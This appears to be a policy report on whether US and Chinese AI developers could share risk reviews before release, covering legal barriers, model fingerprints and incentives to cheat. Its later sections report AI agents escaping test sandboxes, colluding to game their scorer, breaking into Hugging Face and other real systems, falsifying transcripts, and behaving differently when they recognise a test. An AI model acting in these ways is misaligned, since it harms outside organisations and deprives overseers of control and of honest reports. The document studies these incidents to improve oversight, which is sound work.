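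A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet its duties. Under the code, the company prepares a model report on the model, its risks, the tests and the safeguards. It sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day it puts the model on the market. If the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report on time, it can take up to 15 more working days to send the full report. It can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to.

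OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other American developers have signed the code. So some of the companies that would take part in a US–China review have already promised nearly complete risk reports to a public body outside the United States. These reports contain most of what a shared review would need, but the AI Office may receive the full report three weeks after customers start using the model, too late for its comments to affect the release.

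Chinese developers are harder to reach. None was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, although a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. Some Chinese models may also have been too small to qualify for the strictest duties. A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek said that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

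6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and newer Chinese models may well exceed it.

Outsiders can't easily tell what companies have filed. The full reports are confidential, and under the code companies are expected to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce risks. It is also unclear whether a question from the AI Office has ever led a company to change a model.

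Under the code, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term it does not define precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. For a minor update, evaluators might only send prompts and see the answers. For a significant jump in ability, they would get some technical access and much more information. For a step change, they would get full access to the model's inner workings. This scale is sensible for evaluators from the company's own country, but those from a rival country might have to get less access as the advances get bigger, because developers most want to hide their biggest advances.

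### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are a rare case of American and Chinese developers making the same safety promises. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, and to withhold the riskiest models.

The commitments didn't create a review, though. Companies may get evaluations from independent testers or their home governments, and they promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The commitments don't require Z.ai to send a report to Washington or OpenAI to send one to Beijing. Their wording fits separate national review windows much better than an exchange between the two countries.

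Companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Lee and Hedlin report that in late 2026 Z.ai was still preparing a framework for open models with Concordia AI, which suggests that its progress has been slow. Z.ai's signature is useful mainly because an American official looking for a Chinese partner for a trial could start with a company that has already accepted the principle.

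### The cases compared

| Case | Before release? | Access and time | Reviewer from a rival state? | Developer agreed? | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | Use of the models for "a limited period" | No | Yes | None reported |
| UK AISI tests OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes, and afterwards | Deep access for about three months | No | Yes | Repairs and stronger filters |
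| International network's first exercise, 2024 | No | Public model, during October and November | No | Not needed | Better testing methods |
| International network's third exercise, 2025 | Not stated | Unnamed models; length not stated | No | Not stated | Better testing methods |
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025 | No | Some safeguards relaxed, for several weeks | No, but a business rival | Yes | Unclear |
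| CAISI tests DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, 2025 | No | Published models | Yes | Not needed | None known |
| CAISI and UK AISI test Kimi K3, 2026 | After launch, before the weights | Limited tests, published within a week | Yes | No sign of it | None known |
| EU model reports, since 2025 | Due by release; full report can be later | A report, not the model | Not for American developers | Required by law; details in a voluntary code | Not public |
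| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promised | No review of their own | No | Yes, in both countries | Slow progress at Z.ai |

The table includes no case in which a reviewer from a rival state examined a model before release with the developer's consent. British reviewers examined American models before release and with the developers' consent. A reviewer from a rival state assessed Kimi K3 early enough to comment on the open weights, but Moonshot apparently had no part in the assessment.

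In the Kimi K3 case, two foreign institutes produced useful findings within a week of the launch without the developer's help, which also makes the missing combination seem less far-fetched. An easy trial would be to repeat that test with a willing Chinese developer. CAISI would send its draft findings privately, and the developer would respond before publishing the weights. The Chinese government would reasonably ask for a Chinese institute to review an American model on the same terms, and Anthropic has already turned down one Chinese request of that kind.

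## Could rivals exchange reports lawfully and check each other?

If the Californian company emailed its full risk report to Beijing today, it might break American export law. If the company in Hangzhou sent its report to Washington, it might break several Chinese laws. Both governments could solve this by approving the exchange in advance, which would be necessary because their ordinary approval procedures can take much longer than the review itself. Cheating is a harder problem because a false test score in a confidential report could go unnoticed for years, while everyone would see a model go on sale a week early.

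### When a report counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. "Technology" in the regulations means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and emailing it abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", and sharing it in conversation can be one too. If a Chinese citizen without a green card visited a company's office in California to read its report, any technology she saw there would legally count as exported to China.

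Whether the company needs a licence depends partly on what the report contains. A statement that the model solved 70% of a set of hacking tasks probably doesn't count as technology, because nobody could build anything with it, but an account of how the company trained the model to solve them might. The regulations control technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, and for producing certain dangerous pathogens. They make an exception for telling people about a software flaw so that they can repair it, but this might not cover reports to a body that only reads them. Published information is exempt, so the company could send Beijing anything it had already made public.

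The redacted copy, which gives scores in broad bands and omits attack code, would avoid most of these problems. Supervised queries are riskier because nobody knows in advance what the model will answer, and an answer could contain controlled technology.

Whether a report needs a licence can depend as much on who receives it as on what it contains. American companies can send some ordinary technology to China freely, but they need a licence to send it to an organisation on the Entity List. Z.ai, which is one of the more natural partners for a trial because it signed the Seoul commitments, has been on the list since January 2025. An American developer might therefore need a licence to send Z.ai a letter explaining how to repair a weak safeguard.

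Applying for a licence for each report would be too slow, because American agencies have up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. The Commerce Department would instead need to issue a standing licence, or write an exception, for redacted reports sent to named Chinese institutions. It can act quickly, as its June order on Fable 5 showed, but Congress is pushing for tighter restrictions on China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three bills restricting chip technology for China to the annual defence bill. The bills are about chips, but an official who approved sending AI risk reports to Beijing would have to defend the decision to the same lawmakers.

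### Agreeing on when to release

Antitrust law is a problem even for American companies dealing only with each other. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. For agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration, courts use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

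An agreement between rivals to hold back new models for two weeks could look like a limit on output. The companies would reply that the wait is short and exists only to give specialists time to read a report. A court might well accept that and apply the rule of reason, but good intentions alone wouldn't make the agreement lawful. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous.

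On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their evidence includes rival executives' public replies to Amodei's September essay. They argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. But they don't object to a company choosing on its own to slow down, Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

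The safest design would therefore have each government require its own developers to wait. If Congress required 14 days, companies could comply without agreeing to anything with each other. Without a law, each company could announce its own waiting period, as Anthropic did with its 14-day training rule. But a promise to wait only if rivals also wait is much closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust law forbids.

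Chinese developers would face the same risk, because American antitrust law can reach foreign companies whose conduct affects American commerce. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the companies said that Chinese law had required it, and China's commerce ministry backed them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges should respectfully consider a foreign government's statement about its own law but don't have to accept it. The companies won in 2021, after 16 years in court. A published Chinese rule that plainly required the two-week wait would give the Hangzhou company a much better defence than an official's assurance. China's own Anti-Monopoly Law also bars competitors from agreeing to limit output or new product development, though it allows exemptions.

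### The exemption that developers want

Uncertainty about the law can stop cooperation that would probably be legal. Just Security reports that company lawyers don't feel able to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems. The US government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and was still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

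Developers have asked for a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust claims. The main proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. It would protect companies that exchange information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit a model's release, provided that the companies first sent the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction.

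The protection applies only if the exchange or delay has essentially no purpose other than reducing the risk. A company that receives information must also have internal controls to keep its staff from using it for anything else. If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

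This would suit an emergency better than a routine review. Suppose three developers discover that their new models can all escape from the same kind of test environment. They could name the danger in a notice and hold back the models together. In a routine review, the companies would agree to a regular two-week wait before anyone knew whether a particular model had a problem, so they might struggle to name a "specific" risk. They could send a separate notice for each model, but would then have to explain why they also held back the harmless ones.

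The bill would help even less with China. Its definition of a protected participant comes from the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and excludes foreign governments and organisations they openly control. A private Chinese developer might technically qualify, but the bill treats China as a source of the risks, so an American company would have trouble convincing a court that it had sent information to a Chinese rival only to reduce those risks.

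American antitrust officials doubt that the industry needs an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to digging a moat against new competitors, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company didn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies could need protection for a joint delay even if they don't need it for safety talks.

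In 2014 the US government said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also distinguishes between kinds of cooperation, treating that statement as a useful model for exchanging information about flaws, but not necessarily for agreeing on when to release a model. It suggests that companies could use the Justice Department's business-review process, in which they describe a plan and the department says whether it would currently challenge it. Companies planning a review window would do well to use this process, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing.

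It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version in the defence bill earlier in the year. By early December, Congress hadn't released the final text. The older exemption for sharing information about cyber threats is in a 2015 law that expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

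The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests requiring developers that use the safe harbour to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of their risks. The think tank wants to give customers an alternative to Chinese open models. The requirement would also give a shared review more American releases of the kind that most need checking in advance.

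### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

American competitors already exchange some of what a risk report would contain. Under the March 2025 agreement described earlier, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that learns of a new jailbreak this way can test its own models against it and train them to resist it.

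The forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Limiting the exchange to these subjects helps with both, since companies can discuss them without revealing prices or release dates. The exchange also sends information to the people who can use it. The forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether members exchange their most worrying findings or mostly routine ones.

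The forum plans to bring in more developers and explore sharing information with governments. It warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to compulsory reporting. A shared review could have this effect. If OpenAI told Anthropic about a jailbreak and Anthropic then had to describe it in a report sent to Beijing, OpenAI might wait until after Anthropic's release to mention the next one. The rules should let a developer leave out information it received in confidence from another company, as long as it reports its own test results.

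### Chinese rules on sending data abroad

China's strictest rule covers software flaws. Regulations that took effect in September 2021 forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. If the Hangzhou company's model found a new flaw in Chrome, the company could tell Google but not CAISI. If the flaw was in its own product, the company would have two days to report it to China's industry ministry, which shares such reports with the public security ministry. Chinese officials could therefore know about a flaw well before an American reviewer was allowed to.

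China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official permission. CAISI is not a court or a law-enforcement agency, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which investigates export-control violations. A careful lawyer for a Chinese company would therefore ask for permission before sharing a report, especially one that listed the chips the company had used.

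A company also needs to pass a CAC security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, meaning data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under rules from March 2024, companies can assume that their data isn't important unless officials have told them or publicly announced that it is. But officials might well decide that a report on how well a model breaks into networks is important data. The assessment can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, after the CAC accepts the application.

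State secrecy law is the least predictable. It covers scientific and technical secrets as well as military ones, and sending a state secret abroad can be a crime. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also covers other documents and data related to "national security and interests", without precisely defining them. A company might send a report it believed was harmless and find out later that officials disagreed.

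All of this makes it much safer for a Chinese developer to report only to the CAC and let the government send a redacted copy abroad. Officials could approve a standard list of contents in advance, so they would only have to check each new report against it. But if a Chinese report left out the results of a hacking test, American reviewers couldn't tell whether they were omitted because the law required it or because they were embarrassing.

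### Fingerprints for models

Once the report arrives, reviewers need to know that it describes the model customers will use. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can help. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character fingerprint of a model's weights, however large the model. Changing one digit in one parameter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint also reveals nothing useful about the weights, so sending it to Beijing is safe.

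On 1 March the Californian company would calculate the fingerprint of its model and include it in the report. If it published the weights on 15 March, anyone could download them and repeat the calculation. A match would show that the company had released the same weights it fingerprinted.

Checking a hosted model takes more trust, because outsiders don't have the file. An auditor could visit the data centre, choose some of the servers that handle customer requests, and watch staff calculate the fingerprint of the weights on them. Some chips can also produce a signed record of what they have loaded, but reviewers would have to trust the chip's maker, which would probably be American.

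A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the report is true. The company could test a weaker model and attach the fingerprint of a stronger one, or make up the scores. To catch this, somebody has to rerun the tests on the fingerprinted weights. The company could make that easier by also fingerprinting the transcripts of its tests, so it couldn't rewrite them after an accident. An auditor would then pick some transcripts at random and rerun those tests. If the company had faked 5% of them, a sample of 60 would include at least one fake about 95% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question.

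If a company fingerprinted only a score, and the score was a whole number from 0 to 100, a reader in Beijing could work it out by calculating the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched. To prevent this, the company would need to attach a long random number to the score before calculating the fingerprint, and reveal that number only to an auditor.

A fingerprint also doesn't show that the company has no other models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal for finding secret training runs, in which inspectors send calculations to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with unreported training. Governments might need such checks to enforce a limit on training, but they would be excessive for a two-week wait before a public release.

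Updates are the biggest practical problem. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint but may hardly change what the model can do. A new filter, a different set of tools or more computing time per answer can make a model safer or more dangerous without changing its weights or fingerprint. The report should therefore give separate fingerprints for the weights, the filters and the developer's instructions to the model, and plainly list the model's tools and computing limits. For each update, the developer would send the new fingerprints and a note of what had changed. A mismatch would be grounds for a question but would not automatically require a new report.

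### When cheating pays

Leaving honesty aside, a developer gains from breaking the rules when

G > p × L

where *G* is what it gains by cheating, *p* is the chance that someone catches it, and *L* is what it loses if they do. The loss includes fines, lawsuits and customers who leave. The table works through two cases for a developer that earns $65 billion a year.

| | Releasing 14 days early | Hiding a bad test result |
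|---|---|---|
| Gain, *G* | $0.25 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Chance of detection, *p* | 100% | 5% |
| Loss needed to make cheating unprofitable, *G* ÷ *p* | $0.25 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected cost of a $1 million fine | $1 million | $50,000 |

The revenue is a reported figure, and every other input except the fine is an assumption. The gains use the same 10% boost from a new model as the earlier estimate of the cost of a delay. In the second case, the company hides a result that would have led it to spend 90 days improving its safeguards. The 5% chance of detection is a guess, and the real figure could be much higher or lower.

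A bipartisan bill in Congress would require developers to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the civil penalty at $1 million for each violation. A company that released a model two weeks early would earn $250 million. A fine of about $18 million a day would be enough to take away that profit, and a large developer could pay it without going bankrupt.

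A fine can't realistically do the same for a hidden test result, because the loss would have to be $32 billion, about half of the company's annual revenue. Raising the chance of detection is more promising. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports the deception, a 20% chance that an auditor finds it, and a 30% chance that outsiders discover the problem after release. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 50%. The loss would then need to be only $3.2 billion. These percentages are also guesses, but they show why protecting whistleblowers and funding auditors could do more than a larger fine.

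A false report about an open-weight model is easier to expose, because anyone can remove the safeguards after release and measure what the model can do, while a false report about a hosted model could go undetected for much longer. The threat of prison may deter the people who write the reports more than a fine on their company would. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the report was voluntary. This is another reason for an American developer to send its report to Washington first, since a lie told only to Beijing might not break the same law.

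The gain from cheating also depends on what rivals do. A company that releases early while everyone else waits can win their customers for two weeks. Once one company breaks the rule, the others lose more by waiting, so a visible breach could quickly lead to more breaches unless the home government punished it within days.

The calculation works badly when a government takes part in the cheating. If Beijing told a Chinese developer to leave a result out of its report, Beijing would not punish the developer for the omission. The same is true of Washington and an American developer. The other country's main response would be to stop sending its own reports, which would hurt the cheating government only if it found those reports useful.

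### Notice of missile launches

The United States and the Soviet Union made a very short agreement on a similar problem in May 1988. Each promised to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice had to include the planned date, launch area and impact area, and it stayed valid for four days in case the launch was delayed. The two countries sent these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had agreed in 1987 to set up.

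The agreement required very little sensitive information. For a launch from a submarine, the launching country only had to name a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay. It also decided how large an impact area to announce. Neither side had to describe its missiles or explain its tests, and neither had the right to object to the other's tests.

The agreement doesn't provide for inspections. Both countries already had satellites that could detect the heat of a launch and radars that could follow the missile, so an unannounced test would have been obvious. Giving notice also benefited the country running the test, because it made the other side less likely to mistake the test for an attack. This made *p* close to one and *G* close to zero. The arrangement has lasted. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep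 sending these notices. China signed a similar agreement with Russia in 2009, so it has already accepted the principle of launch notification with another nuclear power.

A notice of a model's name, release date and form of release would work in much the same way, because everybody would know if a model appeared without one. The comparison fails for the rest of the report, because satellites can't detect whether a model helped a tester design a virus. The incentives also differ, since a company may profit from surprising its competitors, whereas neither superpower wanted its missile tests to surprise the other. And a developer can use a dangerous model in-house for months without anything for outsiders to detect.

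### Sharing the work of certifying aircraft

The US–China aviation safety agreement of 2005 is closer to a review, because it lets each country's aviation authority use the other's technical findings. For example, if the American authority has checked an airliner's design, the Chinese authority doesn't have to repeat every test before letting Chinese airlines fly it.

The agreement lets the two authorities begin without trusting each other. They first study each other's standards and methods. When they agree that these are similar enough in a particular field, they write detailed procedures for accepting each other's work in it. They signed broad procedures for aircraft design and production in 2017, 12 years after the agreement. American officials had also spent years watching their Chinese counterparts certify a regional jet, the ARJ21, to see how well the process worked. CAISI could similarly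 follow a Chinese review of a model already on sale.

Aircraft are much easier to check than reports about AI. The authority approves a fixed design, and inspectors can visit the factory and compare the finished aircraft with the drawings. Both countries rely on decades-old international standards. If an aircraft crashes, investigators can examine the wreckage and compare what happened with the manufacturer's claims.

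AI has no equivalent standards yet, and a frontier model may be out of date within months, long before two governments could agree on how to certify it. A fingerprint can take the place of the approved design, but two copies with the same fingerprint may behave differently if only one has internet access.

A country can accept another's findings and still make the final decision itself. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. American authorities allowed it to fly again in November 2020, but Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China could protect its passengers by keeping the aircraft on the ground until it was satisfied. But keeping an American model out of China wouldn't stop attackers in a third country from using it against Chinese computers, and neither government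 could withdraw a model whose weights were already public.

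## What dangers would a review before release miss?

A review before release would miss accidents that happen before anyone plans a release, and 2026 had several. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so neither the US nor the Chinese government would have received a report on it.

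### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test in a sandbox, with some safeguards switched off so the test would show their full ability. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents got onto the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

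The test involved two models. One was a prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the one in the test had reduced safeguards.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

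METR's findings are independent but incomplete. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. This is a problem for a risk report, because a fingerprint can show that a company hasn't rewritten a transcript but not that the transcript was accurate in the first place.

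OpenAI had plenty of warning, starting on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to get around the block on internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call team told them they didn't need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

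The first sign came nine weeks before the attack. Somebody needed to stop the tests during those weeks, but a review tied to the launch of a different model would not have given anyone a reason to stop them.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

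Each incident involved a different model. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic doesn't say which of the three models it had already released by then. All three ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public models.

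Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is reasonable for most of what happened, since the models had false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7.

A release review could have helped a little here. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so a developer could easily do such a search while preparing a risk report. If Anthropic had needed to search its records before sending a report on Fable 5 in late May, two weeks before that model's release, it could have found the April incidents about two months sooner. Every risk report should therefore include a search for unauthorised access by any of the developer's recent models, including those it never plans to release. Under that rule, OpenAI's next report after May would have had to describe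 that month's escapes, whichever model the report covered.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

Waiting longer before release could leave more of the danger inside the companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The strongest models would then spend longer visible only to their developers. Developers' own rules also cover internal models less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance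 Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that involve getting around oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Reviewers can also misjudge the models that do reach them, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In its September 2025 safety analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model had shown awareness of being tested in about 13% of automated tests, according to G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting. In one test, the model told the testers it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest. Anthropic took this as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

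Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction *a* of tests. Reviewers would then measure a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *r*

If *r* is 10% and the model recognises 13% of tests (*a*), the tests would measure 8.7%, which is close enough to *r*. But if the model recognised 90% of tests, they would measure only 1%. *a* is hard to estimate because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

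The July incidents suggest that a model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a simulation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, and went ahead. Results from an obvious simulation might therefore exaggerate the danger as well as hide it.

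A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which is a particular problem for a foreign reviewer. Supervised queries without internet access are safer, but they also look more like a test. The best remedy is probably to include in the review records of how the model behaved during ordinary work inside the company, where it had less reason to suspect a test. Those records would contain a lot of confidential information, so only the developer's own government could realistically see them in full.

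### Updates, new tools and altered weights

A review describes a model at one moment, but the product keeps changing afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model and the software around it. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, findings about a model that can only answer questions should lapse when the developer lets it control a web browser.

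Small improvements to a model or its tools can make a large difference. In 2024, METR studied about 150 failures by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and estimated that further training or better tools could plausibly fix about half. When METR corrected one type of mistake by hand in ten failed attempts, the agent succeeded in four. More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into UK AISI's test network at about 60% lower cost than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can find everything that the whole internet will find after release, so developers should set their danger thresholds with a safety margin.

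The developer of a hosted model can tell reviewers about each change, while people who alter open weights don't have to tell anyone. UK AISI easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals. This is evidence of how weak safeguards can be, though it doesn't show that an altered model has already done damage. Reviewers can judge an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards, but they can't predict what thousands of people will have built from it a year later.

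### Controls that act earlier

Several proposals would bring in outsiders or formal checks before a model is ready for release. They address the July accidents more directly than a release window does, but each would be harder for the United States and China to share.

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer and can watch its training and testing as they happen. Amodei proposed them in September and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman promised to match the commitment, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools.

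Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that, because the labs have intellectual property to protect, this falls short of the employee-like access they promised.

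An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have spotted the escapes in May. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of them, so the evaluator would have helped mainly by being free to tell senior managers or the public. Evaluators are less free to do this when their access depends on the company's goodwill. METR admits that, while writing its report on Hugging Face, it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions.

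Neither country would let the other's evaluators work inside its labs. Even discussing training methods with a Chinese specialist in California could count as an export. Anthropic is also wary of what it tells the public. In November, a separate METR study found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Each country could embed its own evaluators and send the other a short statement of their conclusions, but the recipient would have to take the statement on trust.

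A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to developing models as well as deploying them, so a company could write a safety case before a large training run. Because the new model wouldn't exist yet, the case would have to rely on evidence from earlier models and on the strength of the sandbox.

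In a safety case for its training runs last spring, OpenAI might have claimed that its agents couldn't harm anyone outside the company. That claim would have depended on three others: that the agents couldn't work together, that they couldn't reach the internet, and that staff would stop a run if something went wrong. The message board disproved the first of these in mid-May, the escapes had disproved the second by 26 May, and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue cast serious doubt on the third. A written safety case would have given staff a clear reason to stop, though it wouldn't have prevented any of this by itself.

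A good safety case would be among the most sensitive documents a developer has. It would describe the sandbox's defences, which would help a spy break in, and it might reveal the size and timing of the training run. A Chinese developer would be reluctant to tell the US Commerce Department how many chips it was using. At most, the two governments could tell each other that a safety case existed and that an independent reviewer had checked it.

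Reports before internal deployment would be the option closest to the review window. The developer would send its risk report before its staff began using a model for everyday work, rather than before customers did. This would cover the months when a model is available only in-house, but it would still have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A rival government would also learn what the developer could do long before the market did. And outsiders would have trouble catching a developer that never sent the report, since there would be no public launch to alert them.

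Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop ways to verify limits on automated AI research. Those methods might eventually make the earlier controls easier to share.

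### Why release still matters

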